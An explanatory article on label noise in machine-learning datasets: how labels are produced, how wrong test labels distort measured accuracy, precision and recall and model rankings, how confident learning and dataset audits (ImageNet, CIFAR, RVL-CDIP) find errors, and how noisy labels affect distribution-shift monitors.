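# Label noise and uncertain ground truth: effects on measured accuracy and on distribution-shift monitors

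## Where labels come from and how they go wrong

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in the data used to build and test machine-learning classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one class from a fixed list. Developers adjust the program until its answers fit a training set, a collection of inputs each paired with a label that names its class. They then run it on a separate labeled collection, the test set, and measure accuracy by counting how often its answers match the labels. Some labels in both sets are wrong, and some items have no single right label. These problems distort the accuracy figure and alter what the classifier learns. They can also interfere with the monitors meant to warn developers when new data no longer resemble the old.

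An item's true label is the class it belongs to, if there is one. Its observed label is the class that the dataset records. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) starts from the case in which the two always agree, because a fixed function gives every input its true label and the source reports it correctly. Most of the theory concerns what happens when the source is faulty.

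### How people and programs produce labels

For classes that take training to recognise, developers get labels from experts or from a decisive test such as a biopsy. These are about as accurate as labels get, but they are slow and expensive to obtain, so most large datasets use cheaper ones.

Crowd workers are the usual substitute. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour pictures in ten classes. The base pay was three cents for ten images, with a two-minute limit. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, is valuable because the original CIFAR-10 labels can be treated as correct and used to check the new ones.

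Web scraping produces labels without an annotator. Clothing1M, for example, consists of about a million pictures scraped from shopping websites. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) reports that the scraped labels are wrong for 38.26% of the pictures that also have checked labels.

Developers can also write rules that assign labels, for instance that any email containing the word "lottery" is spam. In its experiments, *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) instead used a language model to generate the rules and a tool named Snorkel to merge their outputs into one label per item.

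A language model can also label the items directly, which is appealing because it costs much less than human labeling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, puts the cost of 25,000 labels from a GPT model at $29 and that of 530 human labels at $44. Xu (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, describes language models as close to human accuracy on objective tasks but less consistent on subjective ones, such as those that involve psychological constructs. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on only 90.9% to 94.8% of test items, depending on the dataset, even on the fairly objective task of judging whether another model's answers were correct.

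Labels also depend on how the question is worded. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for each class name and had students remove the pictures that did not fit. Wei and colleagues instead showed workers a picture and asked for its class. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cite work on the image collection ImageNet in which annotators gave significantly different answers when asked in these two ways.

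### Slips, ambiguous items and legitimate disagreement

Researchers often put every disagreement between annotators down to noise. That lumps together three situations which differ in whether a true label exists.

A slip is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who, through tiredness or distraction, marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next. An annotator who doesn't know the answer will make the same mistake both times, which is harder to catch but is the same kind of error.

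An ambiguous item does not contain enough information to settle the question, or fits more than one answer. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used sentences in which people described what they wanted from a new laptop or a new jacket. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy to classify as a jacket, but "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product. The writer had one of the two in mind, so a true label exists, but nobody can recover it from the sentence. Other ambiguous items have more than one right answer. In CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred classes, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both are correct, and either counts as an error only because the dataset allows one label per picture.

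Finally, competent people can understand an item and still label it differently. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts questions such as whether an image contains a bird, where it is reasonable to assume a single true answer, with questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who judge the sentence "You're being ridiculous"; one always finds it offensive and the other never does. The sentence has one label per person, or the proportions in which a population would answer, but no single true label, so neither annotator is wrong.

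A dataset with one label per item doesn't show whether a label is an error or a legitimate reading. *VariErr NLI* (2024) presents a dataset designed to separate the two. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it now rejects it, and more likely a legitimate reading if that annotator still defends it.

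Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data under two definitions of error and got opposite results. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when that meant a label that differed from the consensus, but somewhat lower odds than other items (a ratio of 0.68) when it meant a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves. Still, the reversal suggests that many apparent errors on ambiguous items are disagreements with the consensus that annotators stand by. Preference data, in which people choose which of two language model answers they like better, show a similar pattern. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement on over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of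 those cases to pure annotation error.

Label uncertainty is doubt about the right label, whatever its cause. The definitions that follow are narrower because they all assume that a true label exists.

### The noise rate and the transition matrix

The noise rate, written ε, is the probability that an observed label is wrong. The transition matrix, written T, has more detail: for each true class it gives the probability of each observed label. In symbols, $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of true class *i* carries the observed label *j*. Take a made-up collection of emails in which annotators occasionally mark an ordinary message as spam and quite often let spam through:

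| True label | Observed "ordinary" | Observed "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Spam | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. To get from the matrix to the noise rate one also needs the share of each class, $\pi_i$:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \pi_i \,(1 - T_{ii})$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 emails are ordinary and 100 are spam. On average, annotators label 18 of the ordinary emails "spam" and 20 of the spam emails "ordinary", so the noise rate ε is 3.8%. But of the 98 emails labeled "spam", 18 are ordinary, which is a little over 18%. The noise rate also depends on the mix of classes. If half the emails were spam, annotators with the same error rates for each class would produce a noise rate of 11%.

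The noise rate also depends on which labels are counted as wrong. Gala cites a check in which a dermatologist reviewed 504 images from a dataset of skin photographs and judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled and 69.0% to show the labelled condition clearly. Another 25.5% were compatible with the label but not clear enough to establish it, and the remaining 2.0% were classed as "other". Reporting a noise rate of 3.4% for these data therefore means treating the unclear 25.5% as correctly labelled.

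The matrix also assumes that every item receives exactly one label from a fixed list. That assumption fails for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names, such as those of people and places, in text. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) categorizes the errors of several language-model annotators. In the best set of labels for the text collection OntoNotes, only 9.3% of the errors were names with the wrong type. The rest were missed names, invented names or names marked over the wrong stretch of text.

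### Which items the errors strike

Two datasets with the same noise rate can behave very differently, depending on where the errors fall.

Uniform noise affects all items equally, as when a worker clicks at random on one picture in ten. With five classes and a noise rate of 20%, the matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.05 everywhere else. Theorists like this model because it is easy to analyse, though few real annotators behave this way.

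Class-dependent noise varies with the true class. In CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and automobiles far more than any other classes; Wei and colleagues put the flip rate between the two at roughly 25% to 30%. Workers who mislabeled an animal mostly chose another animal. A single matrix of flip probabilities still describes the noise, but its rows now differ.

Input-dependent noise varies with the item itself, even within a class. A sharp side view of a truck rarely gets a wrong label, and a blurred one from the front often does. No single matrix is then enough, and each input *x* has its own, $T(x)$. (Much of the literature calls the three patterns "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random".)

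Wei and colleagues tested whether human errors on CIFAR-10 are of this last kind. They sorted the images of each true class into five groups of similar appearance and measured how workers had mislabelled each group. They also generated artificial errors for comparison, using one class-level matrix with the same average rates. If noise depended only on class, the five groups in a class would show the same pattern of errors, apart from chance variation. The artificial errors fit this prediction, but the human errors varied between groups, and a statistical test rejected the class-dependent model with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. The exact p-value deserves little weight because the test repeated its measurements ten times on altered copies of the same images, but the differences between groups are clear without it. The result matters for the experiments in later sections, many of which inject uniform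 or class-dependent errors because those are easy to generate.

### One set of images, several noise rates

Three different workers labelled every image in CIFAR-10N, so anyone who uses it must choose which label to keep. That choice sets the noise rate:

| Label kept for each image | Noise rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three | 9.03% |
| First label submitted | 17.23% |
| Second label submitted | 18.12% |
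| Third label submitted | 17.64% |
| A wrong label wherever at least one of the three is wrong | 40.21% |

These figures come from Wei and colleagues. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the majority vote at 9.01%, a negligible difference. Papers usually call the three middle sets "random" labels and often use only the first, so 17.23% appears frequently. A label drawn at random from the three sets would be wrong 17.66% of the time, the average of their error rates.

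The errors also cluster. If each label went wrong independently with probability 17.66%, about 44% of images would have at least one wrong label, but only 40% do. Hard images, hard classes and careless workers would each produce such clustering, and there is evidence of careless workers. The researchers split the images at random into ten batches, yet the first label was wrong for 23.74% of images in one batch and 13.44% in another. Chance differences between the images cannot explain a gap that large, so it must come from differences between the workers.

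Majority voting roughly halves the noise rate here, but it cannot remove an error that all three workers share. The figures imply about 240 images on which all three workers chose the same label and it differed from the official one. Some of these may be mistakes in CIFAR-10 itself, whose labels Wei and colleagues treat as clean. Auditors have found errors in the CIFAR datasets, as in many other well-known benchmarks.

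### Distribution shift, and where labels enter

A test score measures how well a classifier performs on data like the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it takes three basic forms. A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions can illustrate all three.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. If a clinic buys a new camera, the pictures have different colours, but a lesion that was benign is still benign. In label shift, which does not refer to wrong labels, the proportions of the classes change while each class looks as it did before. A screening campaign, for example, might triple the share of melanomas among the patients. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. This can happen when doctors revise the definition of a diagnosis,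 so that the same picture now belongs to a different class. Real shifts are often mixtures of these. Even a pure label shift changes the overall mix of inputs, so a check on inputs alone can sometimes detect it.

Labels enter this process at three points. In training, the classifier is fitted to observed labels. In testing, developers want to know true accuracy, the share of test items on which the model agrees with the true label, but they can compute only measured accuracy, the share on which it agrees with the observed label. Diochnos makes a similar distinction, calling a classifier's error "risk" when the labels come from an honest source and "disagreement rate" when the source may be faulty.

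Labels also play a less obvious role in setting up a monitor. New inputs usually arrive without labels, so a distance-based monitor measures how far they lie from a reference set, meaning the stored training data or statistics of it, and raises an alarm above some threshold. Several of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe first sort the training items by class. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance score, fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to each class and takes the distance from a new input to the nearest one. A truck with the observed label "automobile" is therefore included in the statistics for automobiles. Another detector avoids this problem by using the distance to the closest training items regardless of class, but it measures that distance in the classifier's internal features, which were learned from the same labels.

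## How wrong test labels change measured accuracy

Wrong test labels usually make a good classifier look worse than it is. The size of the effect depends on the noise rate, the number of classes and, above all, whether the classifier's errors match the errors in the labels. The effect is easiest to calculate when they don't match.

### When the errors are independent

Take two classes, a model with true accuracy *a* and a test set with noise rate ε. Assume that label errors strike items regardless of whether the model gets them right. The model then agrees with the observed label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens on a share $a(1-\varepsilon)$ of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on a share $(1-a)\varepsilon$. With only two classes there is only one wrong answer, so two mistakes on the same item count as a success. Measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

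$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = a(1-2\varepsilon) + \varepsilon$$

At a noise rate of 5%, a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores 93.2%, and one with 96% scores 91.4%. Noise raises the score of a model that is right less than half the time, because the wrong labels match its wrong answers more often than they contradict its right ones.

Accidental agreement becomes rarer with more classes. If label errors spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong classes, a wrong model and a wrong label coincide with probability 1/(*K* − 1):

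$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, the same two models score 93.1% and 91.2%. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the second term is negligible, so measured accuracy is approximately $a(1-\varepsilon)$.

Class-dependent noise needs the transition matrix *T* and a matching table for the model, the confusion matrix *C*. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the model assigns an item of true class *i* to class *j*. For each true class, one adds up the chances that the model and the label pick the same class, and then weights the classes by their shares $\pi_i$:

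$$m = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j C_{ij}\,T_{ij}$$

This still assumes independence, but only among items of the same true class.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also assume that the label error rate is known and that the labeler's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, credits Carlotto (2009) with a multi-class relation. Su also finds far fewer papers on testing with wrong labels than on training with them.

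### The ceiling

A perfect model agrees with a test label exactly when the label is correct, so it scores 1 − ε. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that under class-dependent noise no classifier has a higher expected score if the largest entry in each row of *T* is on the diagonal. In the formula above, the inner sum for each true class is a weighted average of the entries in one row of *T*, so it cannot exceed the largest entry. The perfect model reaches this maximum because it puts all its weight on the diagonal entry.

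The condition matters. Suppose annotators marked 60% of spam as "ordinary". A filter that let all spam through would then outscore a perfect one.

The theorem guarantees only the top of the ranking. Even when its condition holds, imperfect models can be ranked in the wrong order, because mistakes on a carefully labelled class lower the score more than mistakes on a badly labelled one. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, annotators mislabelled 2% of the 900 ordinary messages and 20% of the 100 spam messages. A filter that misses 20 spam messages and makes no other mistake has a true accuracy of 98% and an expected score of 95.0%. A filter whose only mistakes are 15 ordinary messages flagged as spam has a higher true accuracy, 98.5%, but a lower expected score, 94.8%. Uniform noise cannot reverse the order of expected scores if the models' errors are independent of the label errors.

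### Smaller gaps and larger test sets

Uniform label noise shrinks the measured accuracy gap between models. With two classes, it multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the noise rate, so the gap between 98% and 96% becomes 1.8 points at a noise rate of 5% and 1.2 points at 20%. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the gap disappears. With many classes, the factor is close to 1 − ε.

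Smaller gaps need larger test sets, and how much larger depends on the design of the comparison. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 98% and 96% models at the usual 5% significance level. If each model is tested on its own random items, the developer needs about 1,140 items per model with correct labels and about 3,440 with 5% label noise. Most of that increase comes from the extra chance variation in each score, which the developer can avoid by testing both models on the same items. Then only the items on which the models give different answers affect the comparison, and with two classes, exactly one model matches the label on each of those items. If the models differ on 4% of items, 5% noise raises the requirement from about 780 items to about 960. In this design, a noise rate of ε multiplies the number of items needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which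 is 1.23 at 5% noise and 2.78 at 20%.

Lam and Stork asked how many noisy test labels are worth one correct label when estimating a single model's error rate, and they describe the number as surprisingly low for realistic noise rates. That holds for moderately accurate models. At a noise rate of 5%, a developer who knows the rate and solves the formula for *a* needs about 1.4 noisy labels per correct one if the model's true accuracy is 80%, but four if it is 98%. Without that correction, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the noisy labels, not of its true accuracy.

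Label errors also account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes of stronger models. With two classes and 5% of labels wrong, a model with 80% true accuracy disagrees with the label on 23% of items and is right in about a sixth of those disagreements. For a model with 98% true accuracy, the share is 72%. The share exceeds half when the labels are wrong more often than the model. According to Cormack and Kołcz in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, spam filtering reached that point long ago, with labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators containing more errors than the best filters make.

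When developers build a "hard" test set from items that earlier models failed, they collect label errors along with the difficult items. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label error rates in several test sets derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet itself. The estimate covers only images on which two dissimilar models agree, so it leaves out many of the difficult ones.

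### When models repeat the label errors

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A perfect model scores 90%. A second model repeats half of the wrong labels and is right about everything else, so its true accuracy is 95%. Its measured accuracy is also 95%, because it agrees with all the correct labels and half of the wrong ones. It therefore scores five points higher than the perfect model, even though it is less accurate.

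A simple identity covers all such cases. Let *r* be the share of mislabelled items on which the model repeats the wrong label, and *q* the share on which it gives the true one. On correctly labelled items, measured and true accuracy count the same successes, so the whole difference comes from the mislabelled items:

$$m - a = \varepsilon\,(r - q)$$

The second model has *r* = *q* = 0.5, so its measured accuracy equals its true accuracy. The perfect model has *r* = 0 and *q* = 1, so its measured accuracy is the full ten points below its true accuracy.

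Without independence, measured and true accuracy can differ by up to ε in either direction. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for this case. By the identity, a score of 93.2% with 5% wrong labels is compatible with any true accuracy from 88.2% to 98.2%. That range is several times wider than the usual gaps between leading models.

Independence can fail even if the model has learned nothing about the labels, because items that are hard for annotators are often hard for models too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) treats noise whose rate varies from item to item and relates measured to true error through a covariance. With two classes, the result is

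$$m = a(1-2\varepsilon) + \varepsilon - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\eta)$$

where *g* is the probability that the model is right on an item and η is the noise rate for that item. If the model is weakest where the labels are worst, the covariance is negative and the score is higher than the simple formula predicts.

Uneven label noise can reverse the ranking of two models even when neither copies anything from the annotators. For example, a test set might be half easy items with 2% noise and half hard items with 18%. A model that is right on 99% of the easy items and 81% of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 83.4%. Another model that is right on 91% of both kinds has a higher true accuracy but scores only 82.8%. A perfect model would still rank first, with a score of 90%.

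A model can have higher measured accuracy than a perfect model only if it predicts individual label errors, which requires the errors to follow a pattern visible in the inputs. Models usually learn such a pattern from training labels produced by the same process as the test labels. A shared process isn't enough when the errors are slips, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button. Nothing in the item reveals such slips, and a model that learns from many examples tends to average them away. Cormack and Kołcz found that the best spam filters made fewer errors than the labels, even when the filters had trained on labels from the same source.

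### Shared errors in a document benchmark

The label errors in RVL-CDIP, a standard test for document classifiers, follow a pattern. The dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers inspect every page over about two years, and concluded that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Many errors run in one direction. For example, 84% of the pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter" went to "memo".

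The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, from LayoutLLM. The reviewers replaced the observed label with another category on 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages. A model that gave the corrected category on all of these could score at most 97.1%, even if it matched the observed label on every other page, including the many that fit no category. LayoutLLM's score means it differed from the observed label on only 480 pages. If the review is right, LayoutLLM must have given the same wrong label as the test set on at least 686 of the 1,166 pages, or 59%.

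Larson and Leach directly measured how often other models repeat the old labels. LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the page image, gave the old label on 75.8% of the relabelled pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. A much simpler linear classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. The relabelled pages make up 3.2% of the test pages with a usable label. By the identity above, the old labels therefore inflate measured accuracy across all test pages with a usable label by 1.9 points for LayoutLMv3 and 0.7 points for the linear classifier.

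Cleaning RVL-CDIP's test set changed which of two models scored higher. Under the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% and a linear classifier that combines word frequencies with image features scored 93.1%. After Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and dropped pages without a usable label, the linear classifier scored 94.8% and LayoutLMv3 94.6%. The linear classifier's result comes from a single run, and a 0.2-point lead is too small to settle which model is better, but LayoutLMv3's 1.7-point lead disappeared. Ten models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP, and so couldn't have learned its errors, gained between 2.9 and 6.4 points from the same changes.

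Part of the explanation is the identification code that the parties stamped on most pages during the litigation. The code has nothing to do with the type of document, but pages with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image classifiers trained on the original labels lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages that fit no category, fit several or remained in doubt, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on all other pages. The classifiers had evidently used the codes to recover labels that the page itself didn't support.

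The creators of RVL-CDIP never defined its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Some of the labels they counted as errors may therefore follow a different filing convention, which the models learned correctly. If so, the models' true accuracy is higher than the audit implies, but the test is still not independent, because the models are reproducing the habits of whoever filed the pages.

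Models can pick up label errors in other ways. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that benchmark makers often copy labels, including wrong ones, from older datasets. Land's method flags suspect labels in tests of language models and of reward models, which score language models' answers. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels the method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with training on the test items or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

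In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) observed ranking reversals on the mislabelled images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They suggest that years of choosing model designs by their scores on the original labels may also have favoured designs that reproduce the errors. Their experiments don't separate this effect from errors that the models learned in training.

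### Precision and recall for a rare class

Wrong test labels can leave measured accuracy almost unchanged while precision and recall fall sharply. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class of interest, and recall is the share of that class that the model flags. When the class is rare, both depend on a small number of items, so a few mislabeled items from the large class can change them substantially.

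A perfect filter on the 1,000 emails flags exactly the 100 spam messages. The annotators labelled 80 of these "spam", along with 18 ordinary messages. The filter's measured accuracy is 96.2%, but its measured precision is 80% and its measured recall is 80 out of 98, or about 82%. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were spam and the annotators kept the same error rates, measured accuracy would rise to 97.8%, because ordinary messages, which are labelled more accurately, would make up nearly the whole test. Measured recall would fall to 29%, since on average about 20 of the 28 messages labelled "spam" would be ordinary.

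These distortions need not all point the same way. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that is right on 80% of each class, with 10% of items in the rare class and a 10% chance that any label is wrong. The measured values follow from the set-up:

| Measure | Against true labels | Against observed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
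| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% |

Measured precision improves because more items from the common class are mislabeled "rare" than the reverse, and some of the classifier's false alarms fall on these items and count as correct. The wrong labels also make the rare class appear to be 18% of items, nearly twice its true share. Foody stresses that recall is independent of how common a class is only when the labels are correct. Textbooks recommend recall partly for that independence.

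Here too, measured accuracy can exceed true accuracy when the classifier and the labels share errors. Foody also simulated a coin-tossing classifier tested against labels that are 30% wrong, with every label error on an item the classifier also gets wrong. If the classes are equally common, its true accuracy of 50% appears as 80%. The case is extreme, but it shows that a classifier with no skill can score highly against poor labels.

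### Tests that only reject correct answers

Some tests err in one direction. A programming task may come with an automatic check that fails every broken program but also fails some working ones, for instance because it demands a function name that the task never mentioned. If the check rejects a share δ of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, then

$$m = a(1-\delta)$$

Without accidental matches between wrong answers and wrong labels, the score is too low for every model that solves anything. With a label error rate of 5%, a model with a true accuracy of 30% scores 28.5% on such a test, while the two-class formula would give 32%. A perfect model still cannot score above 1 − δ unless it knows which answers the check accepts, for example because it has seen the reference solution.

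A check that is too lenient raises measured accuracy. If it accepts a share $\gamma$ of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores $a + (1-a)\gamma$. Weak models gain the most because they submit the most wrong answers.

Image tests that accept one label per picture can also reject correct answers, as with the man holding a flatfish. Accepting additional answers can remedy this, but it can also bias scores upward. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) accepted a corrected class alongside the original label for a 598-image sample from ImageNet-Hard, and the best model gained 10.5 points. Such scoring can never lower a score, because models still get credit for answers that match a wrong original label.

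On the part of the test that comes from ImageNet itself, stricter scoring counted 26% of the same model's former errors as correct but 13% of its former successes as errors. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The two results cover different sets of images and rely on different sources of corrections, so the scoring rule may not explain all of the difference between them. Corrections changed the models' ranking less than their scores. On the ImageNet-Hard sample, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty changed places.

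## What audits of test sets have found

Checking every label in a large test set by hand is slow and expensive, so most auditors use a model to flag suspicious items and ask people to check only those. The first broad audit of test sets did this with a method called confident learning.

### How confident learning picks suspects

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the observed labels, which may be wrong, and a classifier's predicted probability of each class for every item. The earlier example of 1,000 emails, of which annotators labelled 902 "ordinary" and 98 "spam", can show how the method works.

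The probabilities must come from a classifier that didn't train on the item, because classifiers can memorise wrong labels and then predict them confidently. Auditors usually get these out-of-sample probabilities by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every item has a prediction.

The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to class *j* over the items with the observed label *j*:

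$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of those items and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the predicted probability of class *j* for item *x*. Suppose the thresholds are 0.92 for "ordinary" and 0.75 for "spam". Separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that tends to assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

Each email is then counted under the class whose threshold its probability reaches, or under the more probable class if it reaches both thresholds. If the classifier gives an email labelled "ordinary" an 80% probability of being spam, that is a confident disagreement. If it gives 60%, the email isn't counted, because 60% is below the spam threshold and 40% is below the ordinary one. A cruder method that flagged every disagreement would still flag it.

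The counts leave out the uncertain emails, so the method scales each row up to the number of emails with that observed label. With made-up counts, the result might look like this:

| Observed label | Emails | Confidently ordinary | Confidently spam | Estimated truly ordinary | Estimated truly spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ordinary" | 902 | 780 | 16 | 883.9 | 18.1 |
| "Spam" | 98 | 12 | 60 | 16.3 | 81.7 |

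Dividing the last two columns by 1,000 gives the estimated joint table, the probability of each combination of observed and true label. The two kinds of error add up to about 34 emails, a noise rate of 3.4%. Dividing each of these columns by its own total instead gives an estimate of the transition matrix.

The last step is to list the emails whose labels may be wrong. For each email, the auditor subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the observed label. The auditor then ranks the emails from lowest result to highest and flags the first 34, the number of label errors estimated from the table.

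Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the counting step finds every label error under three conditions. The noise must depend only on the true class, each label must be more likely for items of its own class than for items of any other class, and the classifier's probabilities must be accurate enough to keep every item on the correct side of each threshold. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 training images after changing 20% of the labels. It found 86% to 88% of the planted errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. But they planted the errors at rates that depended only on the true class, so the first condition held by design. Wei and colleagues showed that real human errors on CIFAR-10 violate that condition.

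### False flags and missed errors

Confident learning flags a correct label as an error when the classifier is confidently wrong. This tends to happen with unusual examples of a class, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or an "airplane" photographed from inside the cockpit. In a collection of Amazon reviews, the method flagged star ratings that were probably correct because a simple classifier based on averaged word statistics misclassified sarcastic reviews.

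The method also misses any error that the classifier repeats. If most letters in an archive are mislabeled "memo", a classifier trained on part of the archive will predict "memo" for letters in the rest, and its predictions will match the wrong labels. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the same mistake appears in every part of the data. So the systematic errors that most distort a ranking of models are among the hardest for this method to find.

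*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the label errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 don't match well with those people recognise.

When an audit checks only flagged items, the checkers can rule out items flagged by mistake, but they miss any errors that weren't flagged. The audit therefore gives a lower bound on the noise rate, provided that the checkers are right.

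### The 2021 audit of ten datasets

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, then had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers check flagged items. Five workers judged whether each item matched the observed label, the classifier's preferred label, both or neither. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers chose the observed label. On average across the datasets, workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items they checked, and the estimated noise rate was at least 3.3%.

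| Dataset | Content | Flagged items checked | Confirmed | Errors as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small pictures | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small pictures | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | pictures | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | pictures | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
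| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Each row gives wrong labels as a percentage of the flagged labels and as a percentage of the test set. In 20news, 88% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the classifier flagged so few posts that confirmed errors make up only about 1% of the test set. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged items, and the researchers scaled up the result. Three of the ten datasets (QuickDraw, Amazon Reviews and Caltech-256) have no official test set, so their figures cover all the data.

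These figures also count several kinds of case as errors. Of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors, a majority of workers preferred the classifier's label for only 1,428. For 597, a majority said that both labels applied, for 293 that neither did, and for the remaining 598 there was no majority. A clear replacement label therefore existed for only about 3% of the test images.

The researchers had a second group of reviewers, whom they call experts, check their ImageNet results. The experts examined 1,934 images, made up of one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each class that had any. At least two experts judged each image and spent an average of 67 seconds on it, compared with five seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. The two groups found nearly the same share of errors among the flagged images, 41% and 42%, but the workers too often accepted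 the classifier's suggestion when both it and the original label were wrong.

The experts judged 16% of the unflagged images to be mislabelled. Since 89% of ImageNet's test images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. For roughly half of that 20%, both of the labels offered applied to the image. Even so, confident learning missed most of the problems that careful reviewers could see.

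### Rankings on test sets with more errors

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it changed the ranking greatly when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label. On these images, NASNet-large fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet-large predicted the original, wrong label for 19.6% of the images and the corrected one for 66.3%, compared with 6.5% and 82.4% for ResNet-18.

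The researchers then asked how common such images would have to be before the smaller model scored higher overall. They set aside the images without an agreed label, which left a test set in which 2.9% of the images had originally been mislabelled. They then calculated how the models would score on average if correctly labelled images were removed at random, which raises that percentage. They drew no samples, added no errors and retrained no models. Scored against corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 when originally mislabelled images make up 9% of the test set, an increase of about six percentage points. To reach 9%, about 69% of the correctly labelled images must be removed.

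In the same procedure on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 after an increase of five percentage points. That result is based on just 18 mislabelled images. VGG-11 classified 12 of them correctly, and VGG-19 classified seven correctly.

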